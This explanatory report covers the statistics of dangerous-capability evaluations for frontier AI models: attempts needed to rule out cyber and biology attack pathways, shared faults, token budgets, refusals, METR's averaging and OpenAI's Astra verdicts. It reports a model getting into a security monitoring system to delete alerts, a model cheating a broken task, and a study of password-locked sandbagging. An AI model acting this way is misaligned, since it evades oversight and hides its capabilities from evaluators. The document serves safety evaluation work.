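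Clearing the suite needs no correction across pathways. Within a pathway, a correction is needed if any one closed step is enough to clear it, because that is a union-intersection test. For a pathway with three steps, Bonferroni's method lowers the error limit for each step from 5% to 1.67%. By the zero-success formula, closing a step then takes 39 straight failures instead of 29. Testing all three steps in full would take 117 attempts, compared with 29 for a single step named in advance.

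The evaluator rarely needs all 117 attempts. After one success on a step, the evaluator can move on to the next, and testing ends as soon as any step reaches 39 failures. If a model succeeds half the time on each of two steps and never on the third, an evaluator who tests the steps in random order needs about 41 attempts on average.

An evaluator with a good guess about which step is the bottleneck can do better by dividing the error allowance unequally. The evaluator tests that step first and closes the pathway after 31 straight failures. If the model succeeds, the evaluator tests the other two steps and closes the pathway after 51 straight failures on either. The combined risk of error is 4.7%, and if the guess is correct, this approach takes only two more attempts than relying on a single named step.

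The guess needs support from outside the test results. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) describes one way to get it. The framework starts from a collection of representative attack chains and defines a bottleneck as a stage that presents significant hurdles for the attacker. It draws on attack data and interviews with experts, who were also asked to estimate the relative cost of each phase in historical cases. An evaluator can do all of this before the model's first attempt.

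OpenAI's argument about GPT-5.5 worked in the opposite direction, since the company identified the missing judgment from the model's test runs. That helps explain why the model failed, but it is weaker as a reason to rule out Critical, because most failed projects have some step that looks decisive afterwards. OpenAI also had more direct evidence. GPT-5.5 hadn't produced a working critical-severity exploit in any of the software projects, at least in their standard configurations.

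The correction is unnecessary if attackers can't keep their progress and the 10% threshold applies to one complete run. An evaluator could then make 29 attempts at each step and rule out the chain if any step fails all 29. A chain's success rate is the product of the rates for its steps, each measured from where the last one ended, so for the chain to reach 10%, at most one step can have a rate close to 10%. In a three-step chain, the risk of wrongly ruling it out is highest when one step has a rate of 10% and the other two always succeed. That risk is 4.7%, the same as for a single step. If two steps have rates of 32% and the third always succeeds, the chance that either of the first two fails 29 times in a row is about 1 in 30,000.

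### Four pathways with three steps each

Suppose a suite has four pathways with three steps each, and attackers can keep their progress. The table gives the number of attempts needed if the model fails every time and the evaluator completes all the planned tests. The last column assumes independent results.

| Plan | Attempts | Highest risk of false clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Test all 12 steps 29 times and rely on any that close | 348 | 13% |
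| Test all 12 steps 39 times and rely on any that close | 468 | just under 5% |
| Test one named step in each pathway 29 times | 116 | 4.7% |
| Test one named step that all four pathways share 29 times | 29 | 4.7% |

The first plan is worse than the third because it takes three times as many attempts and has almost three times the risk. Its risk is 13% instead of 14% because 29 failures give an error slightly below 5%.

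Testing a step that all the pathways share saves the most work. OpenAI's two pathways had such a step, since a model that lacked consistency could complete neither. But the evaluator has to be sure that every pathway passes through the shared step, and the whole verdict then depends on one task. IEEE calls a fault-tree cut set with only one member a single point of failure. A shared step is a single point of failure for the attacker and also for the evaluation, because a fault in that task could wrongly clear all four pathways at once.

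### Missing steps that someone else can supply

A model that can't do one step may still be dangerous if its user can. Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, found that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. The company still concludes in *Model Evaluation* that the model gives moderately skilled attackers a notable boost and helps highly skilled ones with narrow subtasks. The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members typically set separate thresholds for autonomous attacks and for help to people with little expertise. Showing that a model can't do one step is much better evidence about the first threshold than about the second.

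In one of OpenAI's network scenarios, the model has to notice that a server is running a modified program, find a copy, work out how it functions and then break into the server. Models before GPT-5.3-Codex failed, but they succeeded when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses needed for the exploit. An evaluator who had closed this pathway because the models couldn't find those addresses would have correctly judged what they could do alone, but missed what they could do with someone who knew the addresses.

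If an attacker could supply any one of the three steps, the pathway is closed only if there are at least two steps the model can't do. The evaluator therefore names two steps in advance and requires both to close, which takes 58 attempts per pathway, or 232 for all four. No correction is needed, because if the pathway is open to such an attacker, at least one of the two named steps must be open, and the evaluator can clear the pathway only by wrongly closing that step.

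### Ways around a step

A model may also bypass the step that was supposed to stop it. GPT-5.2-Codex was the first model to solve a scenario called Leaked Token, but it used an attack path the designers hadn't intended. OpenAI fixed the flaw, and GPT-5.3-Codex then failed the scenario.

GPT-5.3-Codex also found unintended shortcuts in two test scenarios. One required it to eavesdrop on network traffic and discover a flaw in a server's encryption, but it instead read the password from a logging service that was forwarding system records. In the other, it set off so many alerts that the system blocked it from finishing, so it found a key in a log, used the key to get into the security monitoring system and deleted the alerts. After OpenAI patched both oversights, the model found the encryption flaw as intended but couldn't complete the other scenario. The shortcut had therefore made up for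 a step the model couldn't do only in the second scenario.

Scoring rules can hide such workarounds. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an attempt counts only if an AI judge confirms that the model exploited the intended vulnerability. This rule is sensible for measuring a particular skill, but it could count a successful break-in as a failure when the aim is to rule out a pathway. On another benchmark, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given, but recalled a different one and used it to take control of the program.

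A workaround is a branch that the analyst left out of the fault tree. A shortcut that exists only because of the test setup doesn't show that the real pathway is open, but before discarding it, an evaluator should check whether real networks have the same weakness. Badly protected logs are not unusual, and OpenAI called both of GPT-5.3-Codex's shortcuts realistic.

### Do single steps predict the whole chain?

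Irregular tested successive OpenAI models on single skills and on multi-stage scenarios, so its results give a rough check. The table shows average success rates. The "product" column multiplies the three single-skill rates. If the steps were independent, this would be the chance of completing a chain that needed each skill once.

| Model | Network attacks | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Evading detection | Product | Multi-stage scenarios |
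|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% | 31% | 0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 88% | 73% | 48% | 31% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 92% | 54% | 49% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% | 59% |

Irregular didn't build the scenarios from the single-skill tasks, and the sets of tasks changed somewhat between models, so the product is not a real forecast. Still, the product is almost the same for the first three models, even though GPT-5.4 Thinking solved five of 11 scenarios and the two models before it solved none. The improvement probably came from skills that the single-skill tasks don't measure, such as planning and recovering from mistakes. OpenAI reports that Irregular interpreted it this way.

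For the first four models, the single-skill scores made the whole chain look easier than it was, which could lead to a false alarm. Astra did slightly better on the scenarios than on evasion alone. An evaluator who took evasion to be the weakest step, and assumed that no chain could succeed more often than its weakest step, would have underestimated Astra's success rate. That kind of error can lead to false clearance.

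Small errors in the step rates matter much more in long chains. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take an expert 20 hours. According to OpenAI, the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the figure as two in ten. If the steps were independent and the model had one try at each, it would need an average success rate of 93% per step to complete the chain 10% of the time, and 95% per step to complete it 20% of the time. Few evaluators could measure 32 step rates precisely enough to distinguish a 93% average from a 95% one.

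### Testing the chain from start to finish

An end-to-end task avoids most of these problems. The model gets the attacker's goal and has to reach it without help, by whatever means it finds. The evaluator doesn't have to guess the bottleneck or correct for choosing it afterwards. An attempt still counts as a success if the model works around a step or recovers from a failed one. If the model fails 29 complete attempts, the evaluator can close the pathway at the 10% threshold, whichever step caused the failures.

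In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI concluded that the most serious cyber risks are best assessed as whole operations or campaigns instead of separate actions. When its experts tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, they supervised for safety and checked the results, but weren't allowed to give the model ideas or steer its research.

Such tests often include too few attempts to show that a model lacks a capability. A model that would complete an attack 10% of the time fails ten attempts in a row 35% of the time, and 16 in a row, the number in OpenAI's network scenarios, 19% of the time. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 29 attempts. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) for each attempt at its simulated networks, so 29 attempts could use 2.9 billion. GPT-5.5's performance was still improving up to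 that limit, so repeated failures would only have shown what the model could not do within it.

An evaluator also learns little from end-to-end failure about what the model could do with help. A model that is stuck on one step and a model that can't do any of them both fail every time. To tell them apart, the evaluator can repeat the test with the hardest step already done, as OpenAI did with the memory addresses. Making 29 complete attempts at each of the four pathways takes 116 runs, and repeating them with one step supplied brings the total to 232. Testing two named steps in each pathway would take the same number of attempts, and each would be shorter, but it wouldn't test whether the model can connect the steps.

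## Shared faults and missing pathways: what the error guarantee leaves out

If a bug stops a model from using its tools, the model may fail all 580 attempts in the example suite even if it has the dangerous capability. The 5% limit on false clearance holds only if the tests work, and it covers only the pathways that the evaluator thought to test.

### Correlated results and common faults

Results on different tasks are often correlated, since a model that is bad at programming will probably fail most hacking tasks. Correlation can't push the false clearance rate above the limit, because a false clearance always requires a mistake on the open pathway's own task. It also helps a harmless model pass. Suppose each of the 20 tests has a 97% chance of clearing its closed pathway. The chance that all 20 clear is 0.97²⁰, or 54%, if the results are independent, and 97% if they are fully correlated.

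Correlation weakens the extra protection that a second open pathway gives. Full correlation can raise the chance of false clearance from 0.25% back to 5%, but no higher.

A fault common to all the tasks can invalidate the error guarantee. The figure of 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, assumes that each attempt at an open pathway has at least a 10% chance of success. If the agent software is broken, that chance may be zero on every attempt, and 29 failures are then certain. The 5% limit no longer holds for any single test, so it doesn't hold for the suite either.

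Let *f* be the chance of a common fault that makes every attempt fail and that the evaluator doesn't notice. For one open pathway with a true success rate of 10%,

P(false clearance) = *f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.9ⁿ

With *f* at 5% and 29 attempts, this is 9.5%. Doubling the attempts lowers it to 5.2%, but no number of attempts can lower it below 5%.

| Chance of an unnoticed common fault | Attempts per task for a 5% total risk | Attempts for 20 tasks |
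|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29 | 580 |
| 1% | 31 | 620 |
| 2% | 34 | 680 |
| 3% | 37 | 740 |
| 4% | 44 | 880 |
| 5% | no number is enough | – |

If only one pathway is open, a fault in the task that tests it sets the same floor on the chance of missing the capability as a shared fault does. Shared faults are worse when several pathways are open. If five are open and each task has an independent 5% chance of a fault, all five tasks are faulty in about one of every three million suites, whereas a shared fault with the same 5% chance hides all five pathways in 5% of suites.

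### Computing budgets that are too small

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model may use in each attempt, often with one cap for a whole suite. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests with caps of up to 50 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million. At that rate, a cap of 10 million would make one or two tasks in a suite of 20 look impossible.

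AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Its example is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is just over five percentage points per doubling, so doubling the budget from 2 million to 4 million tokens would take the model past the 10% threshold.

Under a single token cap, the longest tasks run out first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that the tokens a task requires rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task they could complete 80% of the time from about two hours to 14.

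Larger token budgets help more on some tasks than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. All ten models that attempted the "capture the flag" hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. But going beyond the usual budget added only 0.3 percentage points each on SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) and HealthBench (medical advice). Too small a budget is therefore a more likely fault in hacking tasks than in tasks that ask for written advice, though one medical benchmark is weak evidence about pathogens. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* suggests that the budget was too small in one automated biology test.

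Cost is a weak reason for a low token cap, at least for cyber tasks like those AISI uses. AISI's runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, so 580 runs would cost around $5,800.

### Weak agent software

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three kinds of agent software on general assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the best software and the worst, although the basic version also had different tools. A defect in how the software exchanged data with the provider had hidden half of this gap, which was only 14 points when Starace counted the affected runs as wrong answers.

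Two studies of programming tasks found much smaller effects. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points for the same model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three models and three kinds of software on 642 tasks. The software explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, and the task explained 32%.

These averages are reassuring for ranking models, but under the any-pathway rule a single task can decide the verdict. Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, ran one model with several agent programs on 33 hacking challenges. The two best programs solved 15 each. A much simpler program solved only ten, but it solved two of them in less than four minutes each, and both of the best programs ran out of time on those two. Each program had one run per challenge, so luck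 may explain some of this. Still, an evaluator who used only one of the two best programs would have recorded failures on two challenges the model could solve.

The difference can be far larger when the first attempt at elicitation is poor. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes cyber tests by Meta on which the score rose from 5% to 100% after other researchers improved the elicitation. The model turned out not to be dangerous, but Meta's tests had not established this.

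### Refusals and blocked prompts

A model that refuses a hazard task may still be able to do it. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models requests based on 430 software vulnerabilities. Seven of the models were closed, meaning their developers don't release them for others to run. Five of those seven refused every request that the researchers classed as risky, along with between 28% and 62% of the safe requests. An evaluator who scored refusals as failures would have cleared all five.

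Filters can block even harmless tasks. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tested models on logic puzzles hidden in old shipping records and similar documents. A content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, and the model solved ten of the 14 puzzles it answered. If the blocked attempts count as failures, its success rate is 1.7% instead of 71%. A model with a measured success rate of 1.7% on a hazard task would fail 29 times in a row 61% of the time, and the task would then be cleared.

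Some evaluators count refusals as failures. In its tests on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ends a run at the first refusal and counts it as a failure, though it reports the refusal rate separately. That's reasonable for measuring what a model will do for an ordinary user. But a failure caused by a refusal doesn't rule out the capability, because an attacker may find a way past the refusal.

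One remedy is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) describes this as a model that has no safety mitigations and refuses no requests, and says that developers may have to build one specially for evaluation. An evaluator without access to one should replace blocked attempts with new ones, and report the pathway as undecided if too few attempts go unblocked.

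Evaluators can also mistake a technical failure for a refusal. An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reported that Claude refused 42% of the time. A lack of capacity on the provider's servers had caused these apparent refusals, and the published version withdraws the figure.

### Agents that give up early

A large turn budget doesn't help if the model stops before using it. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) tested two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on 41 tasks. Each task asked for a working attack on a known flaw in V8, a program that runs JavaScript. A grader checked for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. The models had up to 2,000 turns per run, but they ended more than 90% of runs themselves, for example by declaring that further progress was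 impossible.

The researchers then tried two ways to keep the models working. In the first, the software asked the model to continue whenever it stopped, and had it summarise its work when the history grew too long. The second also restarted the model from a summary whenever it began stopping often, and told it to record "impossible" as "not yet achieved". The table shows the share of the 16 capabilities that each model achieved in at least one of three runs, averaged over 21 tasks that a stronger model had solved completely.

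| Rule for ending a run | DeepSeek | MiMo |
|---|---|---|
| The run ends when the model stops | 25.3% | 32.4% |
| The software asks the model to continue | 49.1% | 53.3% |
| The software also restarts it and relabels "impossible" | 51.8% | 67.0% |

Under the original rule, neither model got as far as running its own code. With the last method, DeepSeek did so on two of the 21 tasks and MiMo on five. When the software only asked DeepSeek to continue, though, the average gain fell from 1.57 capabilities in turns 101 to 200 to 0.04 in turns 501 to 600.

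The models' own judgments were too unreliable to rule out a pathway. DeepSeek later achieved the capability in 10.6% of the runs where it had called that capability impossible in its summaries, and MiMo did so in 13.7%. Both rates are more than twice the 5% limit, and longer runs might have raised them.

Models don't always fail by giving up early. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much output as the typical successful one. An evaluator can tell which pattern applies by checking how each failed run ended.

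### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, or because someone trained it to. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, had one team prepare five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify those two. After up to 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the second team classified one of the five correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

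Training worked much better for restoring performance than for detecting the deception. One correct demonstration of the test task was enough to restore both underperforming models to full performance, but training on other tasks didn't work. The training sometimes improved the honest models too, which made detection harder but isn't a drawback for an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do. Using this method on the example suite would require a correct demonstration for each of the 20 tasks. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with passwords may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons.

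Small shortfalls in elicitation can compound into a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, calculate that if each of nine settings retains 90% of a model's performance, the combination retains 39%. A model with a true success rate of 25% would then score 9.7%, just below the threshold. They point out that real settings interact, so one may compensate for another.

### When a better method reopens old tasks

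Failures with one elicitation method, however many, don't show how a model would perform with a better one. In the V8 experiments, none of the 63 runs per model under the original stopping rule reached code execution on the 21 tasks. Another thousand such runs would have given a more precise estimate of the success rate under that rule, but they would not have revealed that MiMo could succeed on five of the tasks with a better method.

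An evaluator with ten methods to choose from could make 30 attempts at a task with one method, or three attempts with each. If every attempt fails, the first plan puts an upper limit of 9.5% on one method's success rate and gives no limit for the other nine. The second plan puts a limit of 63% on each of the ten. Suppose one of the ten methods would succeed half the time and the others never would. Three attempts with each method would find the working one 88% of the time, compared with 10% for 30 attempts with one method picked at random.

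To clear the pathway for all ten methods at the 10% threshold, the evaluator needs 29 failures with each method. Because all ten tests must pass, the evaluator doesn't have to correct for the number of methods, but the suite now takes 5,800 attempts.

Evaluators may also discover new methods during testing. Suppose an evaluator has cleared 19 tasks, and a new tool then raises the success rate on the twentieth from zero to 5%. That pathway is still closed, but the old setup was not the best available, and the new tool might raise the rate on one of the other 19 tasks to 12%. The evaluator has to reopen those 19 tasks because their 551 failures came from the old setup.

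Reopening a cleared task, unlike retesting one that failed to clear, doesn't give an open pathway another chance to be cleared by mistake, because the pathway has to clear again under the better method. A quick screen of five attempts per task, 95 in all, has a 97% chance of catching a task whose success rate the tool has raised to 50%, but only a 41% chance if the tool has raised it to 10%. The screen can find large gains early, but clearing the tasks again takes the full 551 attempts.

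The evaluator can leave a task closed if the new method clearly has no bearing on it. For example, a written biology task can stay closed after the evaluator adds a tool for analysing compiled programs, but almost every task has to be reopened after a larger token budget or a rule against giving up is introduced. The evaluator therefore saves work by developing the methods on practice tasks and starting the 29 attempts per task once the methods stop improving. A better method discovered after the model's release still undermines the old result.

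### Checks for common faults

AISI once misconfigured a cyber task, making it impossible to solve, and the model tried so hard to cheat that it triggered a security alert. A reference solution guards against this by showing that a task can be solved. Saebo and colleagues check that theirs works on the vulnerable software and fails once the flaw is patched. Eisner discards all results unless a perfect solver gets full marks and a program that only copies the text gets none.

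Those checks cover the task and the grader. To check the rest of the setup, the evaluator can add a control task the model is known to be able to do. If the model normally succeeds 90% of the time, three failures in a row would happen by chance only 0.1% of the time, so they almost certainly mean something is broken. Controls that caught three in five shared faults would reduce a 5% risk to 2%, and 34 attempts per task would then be enough.

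Easy controls will miss many of the faults that matter, because a short, harmless task doesn't exhaust the token budget or set off a filter. Controls should be about as long as the hazard tasks and look as dangerous as they do. The 21 V8 tasks come close to this, since a stronger model had already solved them.

Varying the agent software also helps, provided the evaluator tries both programs on every task. If half the tasks use one program and half use another, a single open pathway is still exposed to a fault in whichever program tests it. Suppose each program has an independent 5% chance of a fault, and the model would succeed on 10% of attempts with either program when it works. With 17 attempts per program, or 34 per task, the chance of missing an open pathway is 4.3%. With only one program, that chance stays above 5% however many attempts the evaluator makes. Vats and Golev found that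 each program tended to fail in its own way whichever model it ran, which is a reason to expect different programs to have different faults. But two programs that call the same model through the same provider can still share a content filter.

A budget curve shows how success rises with the number of tokens. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the evaluator METR found that the curve for one combination of model and software had not clearly levelled off, so it repeated the test with four times the tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it. They count growth as weak if it is less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points for the last doubling.

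The evaluator needs a separate curve for each task. If the success rate on one of 20 tasks rises from 0% to 6% in the last doubling of the budget and the others don't change, the average rises by only 0.3 points. A task with no successes has a success curve that stays at zero at any budget, so the evaluator has to plot partial progress instead, such as the number of steps completed. Even a flat progress curve is weak evidence if the agent stopped long before the budget ran out.

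### Pathways nobody listed

Clearing twenty tasks provides no evidence about a twenty-first pathway. The joint bound on the chance of any success in one round is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of attempts at the least-tested pathway. The bound is 95% with one attempt and 100% with none. If a pathway is missing from the list, the bound stays at 100% no matter how many attempts are made at the listed ones.

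Some evaluators deal with this by narrowing the claim. METR limited its conclusion about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to specific threats, such as the automation of AI research. It also relied partly on the model's reasoning traces and on OpenAI's statements about training and elicitation. Narrowing the claim is honest, but it leaves open whether the model is dangerous in other ways.

To go further, the evaluator needs an argument that the list is complete, or that anything missing from it would depend on a step already tested. OpenAI made the second kind of argument when it found that every severe past incident required the same three skills. That argument would cover an unlisted attack that needed those skills, but not a new kind of attack that didn't. End-to-end tasks also help, as long as the test environment contains the unlisted route.

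Two teams can also list pathways separately and use the overlap to estimate how many both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. Suppose one team lists 20 pathways, the other lists 18, and 15 appear on both lists. The first team found 15 of the second team's 18, or 83%. If it also found 83% of all pathways, the total is about 24. The two lists together contain 23, so about one is missing. This estimate is probably too low, since both teams are likely to overlook the same obscure pathways.

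Evaluators know of other pathways but can't test them faithfully. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories, military systems or real crises, and argues that evaluators shouldn't try to reproduce them after recent containment failures.

If a dangerous model's only open pathway is unlisted, the test suite can clear the model every time. If this is true of one dangerous model in five, the evaluator will falsely clear up to 20% of dangerous models for that reason alone, even with perfect tests of every listed pathway.

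## How evaluators combine task results in practice

AI companies and evaluation institutes rarely publish an exact rule for combining many task results into one verdict. Some average the results and some set a threshold for each test, but experts usually make the final decision. METR has made a careful case for averaging, the method that departs furthest from the any-pathway rule.

### METR's case for averaging

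In 2024, METR published an example protocol for testing whether a model could carry out harmful projects on its own. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, from a few minutes at level 0 to between 64 and 256 hours at level 6. The evaluator calculates a score in four steps:

1. Average the repeated runs of each task to get its success rate.
2. Average the success rates within each level.
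3. Add up the seven averages to get a total, *L*.
4. Convert the total to a time of 4^*L* minutes.

A model that averages 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels and zero on the last two has a total of 3.34, which corresponds to 1.7 hours. METR proposed one hour as a very conservative threshold. It thought a model scoring below that was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even if the developer later scaled it up fourfold.

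METR also gave a rule for when to stop running tasks. To show that a model is below a threshold, the evaluator runs every task once and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the score. If the interval includes the threshold, the evaluator can either treat the model as above the threshold or keep rerunning the full set of tasks until the interval lies below it. METR requires a correction for early stopping, for the same reason that clinical trials need one for repeated looks at the data.

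METR objected to using the highest task score, or whether the model ever succeeds, because both measures are noisy and a single memorised task could decide the result. The same model might get a lower rating if tested again, which would make the evaluation look untrustworthy. A developer could also rerun the tests until it got the result it wanted.

Suppose a model succeeds 1% of the time on each of the 20 tasks in the example suite, so every pathway is closed, and the evaluator tries each task once. The model will succeed at least once in 18% of such evaluations, and two evaluations of it will disagree 30% of the time. Suppose another model solves one task half the time and never solves the rest. A developer who can repeat the evaluation up to three times has an 88% chance of getting at least one with no successes.

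METR also had reason to care about reliability. Most of its tasks were routine jobs that a model would need to do to gather resources and become hard to shut down, and a real plan might require dozens of them in sequence. A model that succeeds at each job 10% of the time would almost never complete 24 in a row, while one that succeeds 90% of the time would do so in 8% of tries. Occasional success at one job is therefore weak evidence that a model could carry out such a plan.

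METR accepted that some harmful tasks, such as building a biological weapon, are different because the question is whether the model can succeed at least once in many parallel attempts. It mostly left such tasks out of its suite. For these tasks, it tentatively suggested giving the agent ten times the budget and letting it choose between parallel attempts, retries and one long attempt.

In 2026, METR was still summarising a model's general ability in a single number, its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability. METR's risk assessments, such as the one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, also draw on other evidence.

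### What an average can hide

One of METR's month-long tasks is to find a weakness in a network, write a worm that exploits it and turn the network into a botnet, a group of hijacked computers. Suppose a model averages 100%, 80%, 60% and 30% on the four easiest levels and fails all the harder ones. These averages add up to 2.7, which converts to 42 minutes.

Suppose the model can also complete the botnet task every time. If the top level contains ten tasks, the total rises to 2.8 and the score to 49 minutes, still below METR's one-hour line. If the level contains only two tasks, the score rises to 84 minutes. METR had only one or two tasks at that level, so its score would have changed a lot. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, but its score depends on how many other tasks the evaluator wrote.

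METR told evaluators to check that success becomes rarer as tasks get harder and that a few tasks don't dominate the score. If a model does relatively well on month-long tasks but poorly on short ones, the evaluator should assume the score is misleading. This safeguard is sensible, but it relies on someone noticing the pattern and deciding it is uneven enough to matter.

An average over the example suite can hide an even clearer danger. Suppose the evaluator plans eight attempts at each task, or 160 in all, and clears the model if the 95% confidence interval for its average success rate lies entirely below 10%. A model that always solves one task and never solves any other gets exactly eight successes. The interval then ends at about 9.6%, so this rule clears the model every time. More attempts at each task would narrow the interval around 5%, and the rule would still clear the model.

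Treating any success as proof of danger causes the opposite error. A model with a 1% success rate on every task would have an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in the same 160 attempts, even though all its pathways are closed.

### Confirming a success on fresh tasks

Evaluators can answer METR's objections without averaging if they test further after any success. After the first success on a task, they switch from that task to new variants that require the same skill but that the model can't have seen in training. A memorised solution won't work on these variants, and a lucky success is unlikely to recur. If the plan fixes the number of retests beforehand, the developer can't keep rerunning the evaluation until it likes the result.

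Retesting gives the evaluator two chances to clear an open pathway by mistake, so the two stages have to share the 5% error limit. One solution is to require 35 straight failures at either stage. The risk of clearing a pathway with a 10% success rate is then

0.9³⁵ + (1 − 0.9³⁵) × 0.9³⁵ = 4.9%

The evaluator needs 700 attempts to clear a model that fails every attempt, compared with 580 under the simple rule. Clearing a model that has memorised one task and fails everything else takes 701 attempts, made up of 665 failures on the other 19 tasks, one success on the memorised task and 35 failures on its variants.

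An evaluator needs more than one success on the variants to report "present". Suppose the evaluator tries 20 variants once each. A model with a true success rate just below 10% would solve seven or more only 0.24% of the time, which is within the Bonferroni limit of 0.25% for each of 20 tasks. Seven successes are therefore enough, not counting the success on the original task. A model with a 50% success rate would reach seven 94% of the time, but one with a 30% success rate would reach it only 39% of the time. A pathway that the evaluator neither confirms nor clears remains undecided.

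The variants have to be about as hard as the original task, because failures on harder ones could lead evaluators to rule out a pathway the model can actually complete. Variants also bring back the problem of averaging on a smaller scale. A model that can always break into one kind of server but never into nine others has an average success rate of 10%, but an attacker who can choose the target will care only about the kind it can break into. Evaluators can read the successful transcripts to check whether the successes share a feature such as the type of server.

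### From "cannot rule out" to "present"

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how a company can move from suspicion to confirmation. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches Critical, the highest level of cyber capability, if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws and develop working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. This is an any-pathway rule, though each pathway is demanding.

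On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal tests and from expert assessments. Without yet claiming that Astra had these capabilities, OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

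Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the JavaScript program V8, but the early results were in doubt because of possible contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes a second benchmark that the company built from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra took control of V8 much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on this benchmark, and it used two flaws that nobody had known about, so it can't have remembered them from training.

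OpenAI also retested a success under more realistic conditions. According to the system card OpenAI published two days later, Astra needed 29 hours to produce its first working attack on a web browser. Experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the security measures in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

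OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical 25 days after saying that it couldn't rule this out. Not all the evidence supported this conclusion. Irregular reported that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. An average of 38% would have looked unremarkable, but under the any-pathway rule, Irregular's failures don't offset the successes that OpenAI's experts confirmed on other targets.

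Those two targets, a browser and an operating system, still fall short of the "many" in OpenAI's definition, so OpenAI had to infer the rest from benchmarks and expert judgment. The inference is plausible, and if it is wrong, OpenAI raised a false alarm.

### Several tests, one biological verdict

For biology, OpenAI instead compared Astra's scores on four tests with thresholds based on how well human experts did, to decide whether the model was High, the level below Critical. Since a refusal can hide an ability, OpenAI also calculated an upper bound by counting refusals as successes.

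| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution after three of its four adjusted scores exceeded their thresholds. Without the adjustment, only two would have. OpenAI doesn't explain whether two scores above their thresholds, or one, would have led to the same decision. Under a strict any-pathway rule, one would be enough if each test covered a complete pathway. But these tests cover overlapping laboratory skills that an attacker might need together, so the number of scores above their thresholds is hard to interpret.

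To assess whether Astra was Critical in biology, OpenAI used four further tests, such as predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra fell short on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical. This procedure has the form of an intersection-union test, but OpenAI compared scores with thresholds instead of limiting the chance of a wrong verdict. OpenAI called the thresholds preliminary and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

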